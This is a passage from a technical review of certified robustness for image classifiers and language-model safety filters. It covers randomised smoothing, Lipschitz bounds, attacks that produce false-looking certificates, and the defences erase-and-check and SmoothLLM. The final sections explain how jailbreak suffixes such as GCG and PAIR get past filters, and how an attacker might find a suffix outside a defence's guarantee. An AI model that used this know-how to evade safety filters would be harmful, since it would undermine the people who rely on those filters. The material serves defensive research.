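The flat boundary also shows that the bound is tight. A classifier with that boundary has pA = 0.99, and moving the image slightly more than 1.16 toward the boundary changes g's answer. So nobody can prove a larger radius from the noise level and the two probabilities alone. The true safe distance for a particular network may well be larger, but proving that would require knowing more about the network.

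### The cost of estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the procedure needs many votes to estimate it. If A wins 99,000 of 100,000 votes, the lower bound on pA is about 0.989, and the uncertainty reduces the radius by only about 0.02.

The number of votes matters more for large radii. Even when all n votes agree, pA may be slightly below 1. Its lower bound at 99.9 per cent confidence is the value of p for which pⁿ = 0.001. For 100,000 votes this is 0.99993, so with σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed about 1.9, even if f returns the same class for every possible image. The limit is 1.6 with 10,000 votes and 2.2 with a million.

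More noise raises the largest radius that can be certified but hides more of the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) shows this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With σ = 0.25, the paper's baseline classified 86.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly but could certify none at radius 1. With σ = 1, it certified 19.3 per cent at that radius but classified only 48.0 per cent of unaltered images correctly. The paper's method uses a second smoothed model to choose σ for each image. The theorem still applies if the choice is the same for all nearby images, so the final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii.

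Using a fixed number of votes is also wasteful. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that ten votes may be enough to show that one image can't be certified at the desired radius, while 100,000 may be too few for another. But repeatedly checking the result and stopping when it looks good invalidates the 99.9 per cent confidence. Voráček instead uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that hold for all sample sizes at once. One version updates the bound only when the number of votes reaches a power of two, and allots the k-th update a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of the permitted error. These shares add up to 1, so the total error stays within its limit. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, timed another of Voráček's versions at 25 seconds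 per image on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, compared with 124 seconds for standard smoothing.

Getting an answer from g without a radius takes much less computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 votes, though the program abstained on 12 per cent of images because the vote was too close. An attacker who moves an image almost as far as the radius allows may bring the vote close to half and make the program abstain, even though the exact g would still give the original answer. A user for whom an abstention is as bad as an error needs a certificate that leaves some margin in the vote.

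The 99.9 per cent confidence applies to each certificate separately. A service that certified a million images a day could therefore average up to 1,000 false certificates a day without violating the theorem. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic and Gaussian noise, both of which computers only approximate.

### Intervals and straight lines

Deterministic methods analyse the network directly, so their certificates have no error probability from sampling. The simplest is *interval bound propagation*, which works out the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one score:

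h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), s = h₁ − h₂.

The network outputs "yes" when s is positive. For the input (2, 1), h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1 and s is 2, so the output is "yes".

Suppose an attacker may change each input by up to 0.4. Then x₁ lies between 1.6 and 2.4, and x₂ between 0.6 and 1.4. This makes h₁ at least 2.2 and h₂ at most 1.8, so s is at least 0.4 and the answer is certified.

If the attacker may change each input by 0.6, h₁ can be as low as 1.8 and h₂ as high as 2.2. The bound on s is now −0.4, so the method can't certify the answer, even though the answer is still safe. The bound is too low because h₁ reaches its lowest value only when x₁ is low, and h₂ reaches its highest only when x₁ is high. The intervals don't capture this shared dependence on x₁. In a deep network, these errors feed into the next layer and grow.

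*Linear relaxation* keeps track of the shared inputs by bounding each neuron with a linear function of them. In the example, h₁ always equals x₁ + x₂, because that sum stays positive. The difference x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.2 to 2.2, so h₂ has a kink at zero. Over this range its graph never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends:

h₂ ≤ (11/12) × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.2).

Putting this into the formula for s gives

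s ≥ (x₁ + 23x₂ − 2.2)/12.

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 1.4 and x₂ = 0.4, where it equals 0.7. The answer is therefore certified after all.

An exact method treats the two sides of the kink as separate cases. When x₁ is at least x₂, s equals 2x₂ and is at least 0.8. Otherwise s equals x₁ + x₂, which is larger than 0.8, so the true minimum is 0.8. Repeating the three calculations for other distances shows that intervals certify changes of up to 0.5 in each input and linear relaxation certifies changes of up to 0.83, while the true limit is 1.

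Exact methods become impractical because each neuron whose input may fall on either side of its kink can double the number of cases, so fifty such neurons could produce more than 10¹⁵ cases. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 neuron outputs, and that even networks of that size needed special training that limited what they could learn.

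### Lipschitz bounds

Another approach limits how much a network can magnify any change to its input. A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if the distance between two outputs is never more than L times the distance between their inputs. When a classifier decides by the sign of one score s, its answer can't change within a distance of |s|/L from the input.

In the small network, the first layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), which stretches every ℓ2 distance by √2. The step max(0, ·) never stretches a distance, and the final subtraction stretches by at most √2. Multiplying these factors gives L ≤ 2. At the input (2, 1) the score is 2, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 2/2 = 1. This radius is exact because the nearest input with a score of zero, (2, 0), is at distance 1.

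Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants usually gives a much smaller certified radius than the network's true constant would. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4, and the certified radius is a quarter of what it could be. Calculating a network's exact constant is NP-hard (*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, 2025), so no known method does it efficiently for every network.

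Researchers therefore design networks for which the product is accurate. Most use layers with a constant of 1, often built from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certificate for a network with several classes in the ℓ2 norm:

R = (top score − second score)/(√2 × L).

The formula divides by √2 because two scores can move in opposite directions. With L = 1, a gap of 0.71 between the scores certifies a radius of 0.5. The formula works for any network of this kind, but the gaps may be tiny unless training widens them, so developers use a loss function that penalises small gaps. Standard attention layers, which most language models use, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Transformers are built from these layers, and Brau and colleagues know of none that has been certified at radii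 comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images.

| Method | Work per certificate | Tightness | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | Can double with each undecided neuron | Finds the true limit | Small |
| Linear relaxation | More than intervals, and too slow for most real-time use | Depends on the number of undecided neurons | Small to medium |
| Interval propagation | About two ordinary runs | Loose unless training keeps the intervals narrow | Layered networks trained for it |
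| Global Lipschitz bound | One ordinary run | Good only if the layers barely distort distances | Networks designed for it |
| Randomised smoothing | Usually 10,000 to 100,000 runs | Best possible from the vote alone | Any classifier that copes with noise |

### Certified accuracy and single certificates

*Certified accuracy* at radius r is the share of test inputs that a system classifies correctly and certifies at a radius of at least r. Suppose a system labels 400 of 500 test images correctly and certifies 300 of those at radius 0.5. Its ordinary accuracy is 80 per cent and its certified accuracy at that radius is 60 per cent. The 60 per cent is a lower bound on accuracy under attack within that radius, because some of the other 100 correct answers may also be robust, even though they are not certified.

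Suppose the system also certifies 20 of its wrong answers. Evaluators can exclude these from certified accuracy because the test set includes the right labels. In use, nobody has the labels, so those 20 certificates look just like the other 300. A certificate issued at run time shows that the answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. Vo, Haq and colleagues, in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, warn users not to treat a large radius as evidence of a correct label.

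The region certified at run time is also centred on the image the model received, which an attacker may already have altered. If the alteration was smaller than the certified radius, the original image lies inside that region and would have received the same answer. The certificate does not cover the original if the alteration was larger.

The test-set average describes how the system performs on images like those in the test set. A user can't tell whether a particular image belongs to the certified share without running the certification procedure, which took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per ImageNet image.

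### Published figures

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 67 per cent. Later gains came largely from *denoised smoothing*, which passes the noisy copies through a noise-removing model first so that an ordinary pretrained classifier can classify them. The best noise removers are diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

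In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) observed that diffusion denoisers misestimate the noise and pass slightly unnatural images to the classifier. They searched for the noise that would mislead the classifier most and trained the classifier on the resulting images. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled up the Lipschitz approach. They adapted the training steps to keep the matrices orthogonal and replaced convolutions with shifts of the image features, which preserve distances exactly. This let them train networks with up to two billion parameters.

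| Dataset | Source | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Runs per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 100,000 |
| ImageNet | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.5 | 74% | 79% | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 1.0 | 64% | 79% | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | Hu and colleagues | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% | 1 |
| ImageNet | Hu and colleagues | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% | 1 |
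| CIFAR-10 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.5 | 62.8% | 75.2% | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hu and colleagues | 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% | 1 |

The 74 per cent was measured on only 100 test images, so sampling error could shift it by about nine points either way. The best earlier version of the method scored 68 per cent, so the difference could be partly luck. On CIFAR-10 the progress is mostly at larger radii. At a radius of 0.5, a method from 2019 called SmoothAdv had already reached 63.4 per cent, but at a radius of 1 the new method scored 46.6 per cent against 39.6.

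Smoothing also lowers accuracy on images that haven't been attacked. BEiT, a large image classifier, gets 88.6 per cent of ImageNet images right without any defence, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025). When Sun and colleagues used it in denoised smoothing without further training, it got 74.4 per cent right with σ = 0.5 and 56.0 per cent with σ = 1. In each of the thousands of runs, the image passes through a diffusion model with 552 million parameters before it reaches the classifier.

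On ImageNet, the Lipschitz networks lag far behind. Hu and colleagues improved on the earlier Lipschitz result of 14.2 per cent at radius 1, but their network classifies only 41 per cent of unaltered images correctly. On CIFAR-10, where they added generated images to the training data, the gap is much smaller, and a certificate needs only one run of the network.

Lin and colleagues report a much higher figure for CIFAR-10, 81.1 per cent at radius 0.5, in 0.7 seconds per image. They treat the network as approximately linear around the image and estimate from this how noise would affect its scores. They then draw votes from a simple probability distribution fitted to that estimate, rather than counting votes from noisy copies. Their confidence bound covers the random draws, but not the error in the approximation.

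Their own comparison suggests that this error is large. The network was not trained on noisy images. When they applied standard smoothing to a classifier without such training, using σ = 0.5 and real noisy copies, it certified 0.8 per cent of images at radius 0.5, and only 8.4 per cent were correct even at radius zero. If the two networks were the same, as the description suggests, the 81.1 per cent figure can't describe the smoothed classifier that the theorem covers. Anyone who relied on those radii would risk an in-class failure, in which an attacker stays within the stated distance and still changes the answer.

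## What a certified radius leaves out

Classifiers trained on ImageNet usually take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 change of 0.5 evenly over all of them, each number moves by 0.5/√150,528, or about 0.0013, which is a third of one brightness level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so they could not record this change.

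Brightening the whole image by one level, which no viewer would notice, is a change of √150,528/255, or about 1.5. This is outside a radius of 0.5 or even 1. The model may well give the brighter image the same label, but the certificate does not guarantee that it will.

### Patches, shifts and other norms

A sticker of 20 by 20 pixels covers less than 1 per cent of the image. If it changes every colour value it covers by 0.5, the ℓ2 distance from the original image is 17. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) lists attacks with physical objects, including patches that made a vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

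Small movements of the whole picture are also large when measured by the norm. Suppose a picture has one straight vertical edge from top to bottom, where the brightness changes by a tenth of the full range. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes the 224 pixels along that edge, which amounts to a distance of 2.6. A photograph has many edges, so the distance is usually larger. Rotating the picture by one degree moves the pixels at the middle of each side by about two pixels and those in the corners by almost three.

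Guarantees for such changes need a different measure of size. According to Mangal and colleagues, researchers have described rotations by parameters such as the angle, and bounded those parameters instead of the pixel values. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) applies a similar idea to radar images by taking the vote over simulated changes of viewpoint instead of random noise. With the same number of votes, this method withstood the tested attacks better than randomised smoothing but required more computation.

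The choice of norm matters even for faint noise. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single number. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) work out what a certificate in one norm guarantees in another. For an image of d numbers, an ℓ2 radius of r covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d. At a radius of 0.5, that is the third of a level calculated above. Attack benchmarks for ImageNet commonly allow changes of up to four levels, and an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of about 6.1 to cover all such changes.

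*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies a detector of malicious network traffic in the ℓ2 norm, but its attackers are limited by an ℓ∞ bound: they may change each feature they control by up to 0.30. Changing ten features by that much gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.95. The paper warns against treating the result as a full ℓ∞ certificate.

### Strong certificates for wrong labels

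An attacker outside the ball can change the certificate as well as the label. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, made classifiers give wrong labels and issue large certificates for them.

Most attacks limit the size of the change δ. The Shadow Attack of Ghiasi and colleagues drops that limit and penalises features of the change that people would notice. It looks for the δ that minimises

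loss(x + δ, wrong label) + a × C(δ) + b × TV(δ) + c × D(δ).

The penalty C grows with the average change in each colour channel, TV (total variation) grows with differences between neighbouring pixels, and D grows when the red, green and blue channels change by different amounts. The weights a, b and c balance the penalties. The result tends to be a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas that can be very large in the ℓ2 norm.

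To attack randomised smoothing, Ghiasi and colleagues averaged the loss over 400 noisy copies of the image. This pushes nearly all the copies towards the same wrong label, and a one-sided vote among them produces a large radius. The attack found a wrongly labelled image for every test image on which the classifier had not abstained. It still succeeded on 98.5 per cent when restricted to changes that were identical in all three colour channels. In one example, the classifier labelled a black swan as a hook.

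| Dataset | Noise level σ | Mean radius, ordinary images | Mean radius, attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attack images had larger radii on average than ordinary ones. That is true for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it holds only at the lowest noise level, and barely. To save computing time, they tried only ten wrong classes per ImageNet image, so an attacker who tried more might do better. They support their claim that the changes look natural by showing example images rather than testing this on viewers.

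The attack worked on networks trained for interval bounds too. With a certified ℓ∞ radius of eight levels, eight larger CIFAR-10 networks correctly labelled and certified 29 per cent of ordinary images on average. They wrongly labelled and certified 33 per cent of attack images. At a radius of two levels, the figures were 46 and 50 per cent. (The paper's text puts the last figure at roughly 15 per cent, which does not match its own table.)

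These are out-of-class failures. Each certificate was true, because no small change to the attack image would have altered its label, but the attacker had already made a large change to produce that image.

### What a user can infer from a certificate

Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a certificate shows neither that the label is right nor that the input is unaltered. Their example is a classifier that ignores the image and always gives the same class a probability of 0.75. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every image a radius of 0.34. If there are ten equally common classes, nine tenths of the certified answers are wrong.

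The size of the radius might still help identify adversarial examples, since they often lie close to a boundary between classes. Cullen and colleagues accept this as a rule of thumb without theoretical support. Using it would have helped somewhat against the Shadow Attack on ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. On CIFAR-10 it would have misled users, because the attack images had the larger radii. An attacker who knows that users trust large radii can try to create images that have them.

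### Radii that are too large

Local robustness requires the same answer everywhere in the ball. This is desirable only if the right answer is also the same throughout, and at large radii it may not be.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They looked for changes within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, which lets an attacker change every pixel by up to 102 of the 255 levels. At a radius of 0.5, the attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be robust on two images with different labels.

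For each of 100 test digits, the automated attack searched the other classes for the most similar image, after trying small rotations and shifts, and used that image to alter the original within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled samples of the results. At least 70 per cent of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37 per cent of the automated images and 88 per cent of the handmade ones. At a radius of 0.3, the figures were 21 and 26 per cent.

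Tramèr and colleagues gave the images to a network with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at radius 0.4. On the automated images, it gave the original label 96 per cent of the time, but its label matched the people's only 63 per cent of the time. On the handmade images, the labels matched 12 per cent of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof was correct, and the network was insensitive to the changes, as certified, but many of the changes had turned one digit into another.

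Undefended networks did better on these images. When a change of at most 0.4 had altered the people's answer, an undefended network agreed with the new answer 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for Binary-ABS, a defended network that withstands many ordinary ℓ∞ attacks. Among networks trained on adversarial examples, those trained against larger changes agreed with people less.

Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem because MNIST contains only neat, centred digits, which a network can classify correctly using crude cues that survive large changes. For example, the number of bright pixels is fairly predictive of an 8 in this dataset. Training on rotated and shifted digits made these cues less useful and improved agreement with people, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

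A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it always placed images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself. Anyone who had one could classify every new image correctly by taking one labelled example of each class and giving the image the label of the nearest example.

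Whether a certificate covers images of a different class depends partly on its radius. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19. Replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry changed the image by 22. An ImageNet certificate with a radius of 0.5 or 1 is therefore unlikely to cover a change of class unless the object is tiny or the image is already ambiguous.

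The problem is more immediate on CIFAR-10, where the standard ℓ∞ benchmark lets each color value change by up to eight levels. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that some of the benchmark's attack images are invalid as tests, though its human study had only three participants. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that successful attacks within eight levels sometimes also changed what people saw, for instance from a house to a road. That note defends its authors' own method, so they had an interest in finding the attacks unfair.

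A short addition can also change whether a text is harmful. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a request for bomb-making instructions. Adding "Do not answer this" makes the request arguably harmless, so a filter certified to ignore every short addition would misclassify it.

### Robust models and human judgement outside the ball

Training for robustness might also improve a model's judgement on images outside the ball, where it has no guarantee. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with uncertified ImageNet models trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of four sizes. An image generator produced 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of four models disagree. Ten people then chose between the two models' labels for each picture.

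The four models matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched them about 86 per cent of the time. The models' average had to be 50 per cent, because on each picture exactly one of the two models could match a given person's choice. But no model stood out, which is informative because one that judged pictures as people do could have scored about 86 per cent, with the others scoring lower.

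Seventeen other robust models that were not used to make the pictures give a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of these models agreed with people more often.

Robust training seems to have some effect. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated altered images that a network still responded to as it did to the original. People recognised the images generated for an ℓ2-robust network better than those for a standard one, although much of what the robust network ignored was still specific to that network.

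### How a published certificate can help an attacker

*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can use certificates to find smaller changes that still flip an image's label. If the original image has a certified radius of r, she knows that no image within r will change the label, so she steps just beyond it. She checks the certificate there and steps again, until the label changes. That last image has its own certified radius, and every image within it gets the same wrong label, so she can move that far back towards the original and still succeed.

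On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the new attack's successful attempts changed the image by a median of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for projected gradient descent, a standard attack. Both succeeded on just over 90 per cent of images, but the new attack took about a quarter of the time. On ImageNet at the same noise level, the new attack succeeded on 63 per cent of images with a median change of 1.14, while projected gradient descent succeeded on 82 per cent with a median of 2.05. Those medians cover only successful attacks, so the new attack's may be lower partly because the images it succeeded on were easier to attack.

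The certificates remained valid. A typical successful change was 56 per cent larger than the certified radius on CIFAR-10 and more than twice the radius on ImageNet. Publishing the radius makes attacks beyond it easier but doesn't weaken the guarantee, which already covers attackers who know everything about the model.

Cullen and colleagues advise operators to keep both certificates and class probabilities confidential, because anyone who knows the probabilities and σ can calculate the radius. This hinders outsiders who can only query the system, but it does not stop someone who has a copy of the model and can run the certification herself.

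### The dispute over norm-bounded certificates

Cullen and colleagues (2025) argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Users who hear of a guarantee may neglect other protections, and they may not know that it covers only small changes, as measured by one norm.

The technical part of Cullen and colleagues' argument is well supported, since the Shadow Attack did what their theorem allows. The part about users is a conjecture. Cullen and colleagues did not measure what people believe when shown a certificate, and they call for research on the question. They rely partly on a comparison with differential privacy, where companies could use a formal guarantee as advertising.

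Mangal and colleagues had defended norm-bounded certificates as worthwhile two years earlier, though they accepted that real attackers need not stay inside a norm ball, that many cannot control every pixel, and that few practitioners use certified defences.

One argument for norm-bounded robustness is that it is a minimal requirement. If noise that nobody can see changes a model's answer, the model must be wrong about either the original image or the altered one. This is convincing for small radii, where the noise doesn't change the right answer. It does not hold for MNIST at a radius of 0.4, where the right answer changed and the certified network was wrong because it kept its old one. Even at small radii, a model that meets the requirement can still be fooled by a sticker or a change in lighting.

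Mangal and colleagues add that norm-bounded robustness has other benefits, citing studies in which it improved resistance to other kinds of change. Reznik and colleagues' results give reason not to assume that it also makes a model's judgements more like a human's. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes helps against large changes that the model ignores.

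They also argue that nobody can formally specify which images are similar in meaning. A second model could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both models at once. The theorem of Tramèr and colleagues supports this argument, since a perfect measure of similarity would already solve the task. This explains why researchers use norms, but it does not make a norm a good substitute for similarity. Researchers can also extend the guarantee step by step without a complete definition of similarity, as the work on rotations shows.

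Mangal and colleagues also hold that proof ends the cycle in which defenders patch a model and attackers break it again. The evidence supports this within the certified radius, where the attack that used certificates never succeeded. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), an adaptive attack on a safety filter for text and images optimised the certified probability directly, but broke none of the certificates in a test on 20 examples.

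Attackers can still work outside the certified ball. The Shadow Attack did so in response to certified defences, just as earlier attacks responded to uncertified ones. Hu and colleagues consider even the 0.1 per cent error rate of randomised smoothing too high for security-critical uses, yet the Shadow Attack succeeded on nearly every image without exploiting that error. Attackers can also target the certifier's code. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in a certifier by Leino and others that let specially made inputs receive a certificate at any radius.

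Mangal and colleagues also give conditions under which certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Their theorem assumes that inputs with different true labels lie at least two radii apart, and that the true label stays the same throughout each ball. They call these assumptions mild. The second one fails for the MNIST network, and its accuracy on the handmade images was far below its certified accuracy. Checking the distances between images in the dataset would not have exposed the problem, because the altered digits were not in it.

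Both sides think a missing certificate can be somewhat useful as a warning. Mangal and colleagues suggest that a system could reject uncertified inputs or pass them to a person, and Cullen and colleagues consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable signal that certification now provides. But in the 2019 ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, such a rule at radius 0.5 could have flagged up to half of all ordinary images. It also wouldn't reliably catch an attacker who aims for large certificates. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the mean radius is below 0.5 for ordinary images and above 0.5 for Shadow Attack images, so a threshold of 0.5 would probably have stopped a larger share of the ordinary images than of the attacks.

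## Certificates for language models against altered prompts

A language model reads a prompt as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to images, but there is no obvious way to add it to tokens, because a token cannot change slightly, as a pixel can. Certificates for text therefore count edits, meaning the characters or tokens that an attacker has replaced, added or deleted.

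The meaning of a certificate depends on which edits count. *Hamming distance* counts only replacements, so it compares texts of equal length. *Edit distance* also counts additions and deletions. Adding a letter at the start of a sentence is one edit, but it shifts every later letter.

Assuming a small change is also harder to justify for prompts than for images. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to give a harmful answer that its developers trained it to withhold. The attacker is usually the user, and *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) points out that she has no need to hide her changes. A limit of, say, 20 added tokens reflects the attacks that researchers have seen. The best known, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), automatically searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful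 request.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues' method, erase-and-check, protects a *safety filter*, a program that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Altered prompts can get past such filters. One they built from DistilBERT, a small language model, caught all 120 harmful test prompts in their original form but none after GCG added 12 tokens.

Erase-and-check defends against added endings by deleting the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. It runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of them.

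If the attacker added no more than d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request. If the filter flags that request, erase-and-check flags the altered prompt too. Erase-and-check therefore catches at least as large a share of harmful prompts under any such attack as the filter catches without one. Without an attack, the filter caught 100 per cent when built from DistilBERT and 92 per cent when built from Llama 2, a larger model.

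The theorem applies to any attacker who leaves the whole original request in place and adds at most d tokens, however she chooses them. But the filter's accuracy on unaltered requests has to be measured by testing. With no misses in 120 prompts, a true miss rate of up to about 2.5 per cent is still plausible. The training and test prompts also came from the same collection, so the filter's accuracy on other kinds of harmful request could be lower.

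A filter that flagged everything would get a perfect certificate, so Kumar and colleagues also tested safe prompts. When the filter checked versions with up to 20 tokens deleted from the end, the method labelled about 98 per cent of safe prompts correctly with DistilBERT and 97 per cent with Llama 2. Each extra version is another chance for a false alarm, partly because deletions can change a prompt's meaning. If the method may delete words anywhere, "What should I never mix with bleach?" can become "What should I mix with bleach?", and if the filter flags that version, the method blocks the original question.

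The number of filter runs depends on where the attacker may add tokens. If the tokens can only go at the end, covering up to 20 of them takes 21 runs. If they can go anywhere in the prompt, the method must try every combination of deletions, which means 60,460 versions for a 20-token prompt and up to six deletions. Even with the small filter, Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 28 seconds per prompt with a limit of six, and an attacker who knows the limit can get outside the guarantee by adding a seventh token.

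### SmoothLLM and the k-unstable premise

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, apply a vote to the language model's own answers:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and replace a random q per cent of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy, and have a judge program label each answer as harmful or harmless.
3. Take the majority label and return one of the answers that has it.

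SmoothLLM works well against GCG because the strings GCG adds to prompts are brittle. Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98 per cent of attempts against Vicuna, an open model. SmoothLLM reduced this to below 1 per cent when it used more than six copies of the prompt.

The certificate takes this brittleness as a premise. Robey and colleagues call an added string, or suffix, *k-unstable* if the attack fails exactly when k or more of the suffix's characters have changed. Suppose the prompt has m characters, s of them in the suffix, and each copy has M characters replaced at random. The chance that exactly i of the replacements fall in the suffix is

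C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. (The paper misprints the first factor as C(M, i).) Adding up these chances from i = k upwards gives the probability a that a copy is harmless, apart from a small correction for replacements that happen to match the old character.

The defence succeeds if at least half the copies are harmless. With ten copies, it succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time if a is 0.9 and 83 per cent if a is 0.6, so voting helps a great deal when most copies are harmless. When most are harmful, voting makes matters worse, and the defence succeeds only 37 per cent of the time if a is 0.4.

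This theorem holds only if the model reacts to altered suffixes in the assumed way, whereas the smoothing theorem for images holds for any classifier. Whether the model does react that way is most of what a user would want to know. Robey and colleagues call the assumption "simplifying" and support it with their tests on GCG. The theorem also assumes that the judge's labels are correct. When the copies of the prompt were badly garbled, the model often replied that the question made no sense, and some judges counted that reply as a jailbreak.

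The premise is less plausible for attacks written in fluent language, since a sentence with a few typing errors usually keeps its meaning. SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, against Vicuna and GPT-4, though it reduced the rate 29-fold against GPT-3.5.

The defence runs the model N times for each prompt and lowers the quality of ordinary answers. With 20 copies and 5 per cent of characters changed, Vicuna's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77.4 to 71.9 per cent.

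### A gradual decline instead of a threshold

If the premise were true, the success rate of an attack would drop to zero at some number of changed characters. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured it on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found a gradual decline that levelled off above zero. For GCG against Llama 2, with k characters replaced at random, their fitted curve is

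success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

When the replaced characters were next to each other, the attack success rate levelled off at about 4 per cent. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's data show that the old premise, that attacks always fail beyond k changes, is too optimistic, although they call it "overly conservative".

They replace it with a probabilistic one. A suffix is *(k, ε)-unstable* if a copy with at least k changes to the suffix causes a jailbreak with probability at most ε. The chance that a copy does not cause a jailbreak is then at least (1 − ε) times the chance that k or more changes fall in the suffix.

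In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked case, an organisation wants the defence to succeed 95 per cent of the time and accepts an ε of 0.05. The curve falls below 5 per cent at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence replaces 24 characters in each copy. The probability that at least six of these are in the suffix is 0.978, so a is at least 0.929. They suggest ten copies, but by their formula two would be enough to reach 95 per cent, and ten would succeed more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

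The measurements do not justify such a high figure. The definition requires that each suffix have at most a 5 per cent chance of surviving the changes, but the curve shows an average over many suffixes. If every suffix survives 5 per cent of the time, ten copies will almost always outvote it. But the average would be the same if one suffix in twenty survived nearly every change. Voting would be useless against that suffix, and an attacker could keep trying until she found it.

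For erase-and-check, anyone can tell whether an attack belongs to the adversary class by counting the added tokens. Inspecting a prompt doesn't show whether its suffix is unstable, meaning that random changes would stop it from working, because that depends on how the model responds to a vast number of altered versions. Researchers can only estimate instability from the attacks they already have, so in practice the class consists of attacks that behave like the known ones. An attacker who finds a suffix that survives random changes is outside the class, and doesn't need more access, more computing power or a longer prompt to get there.

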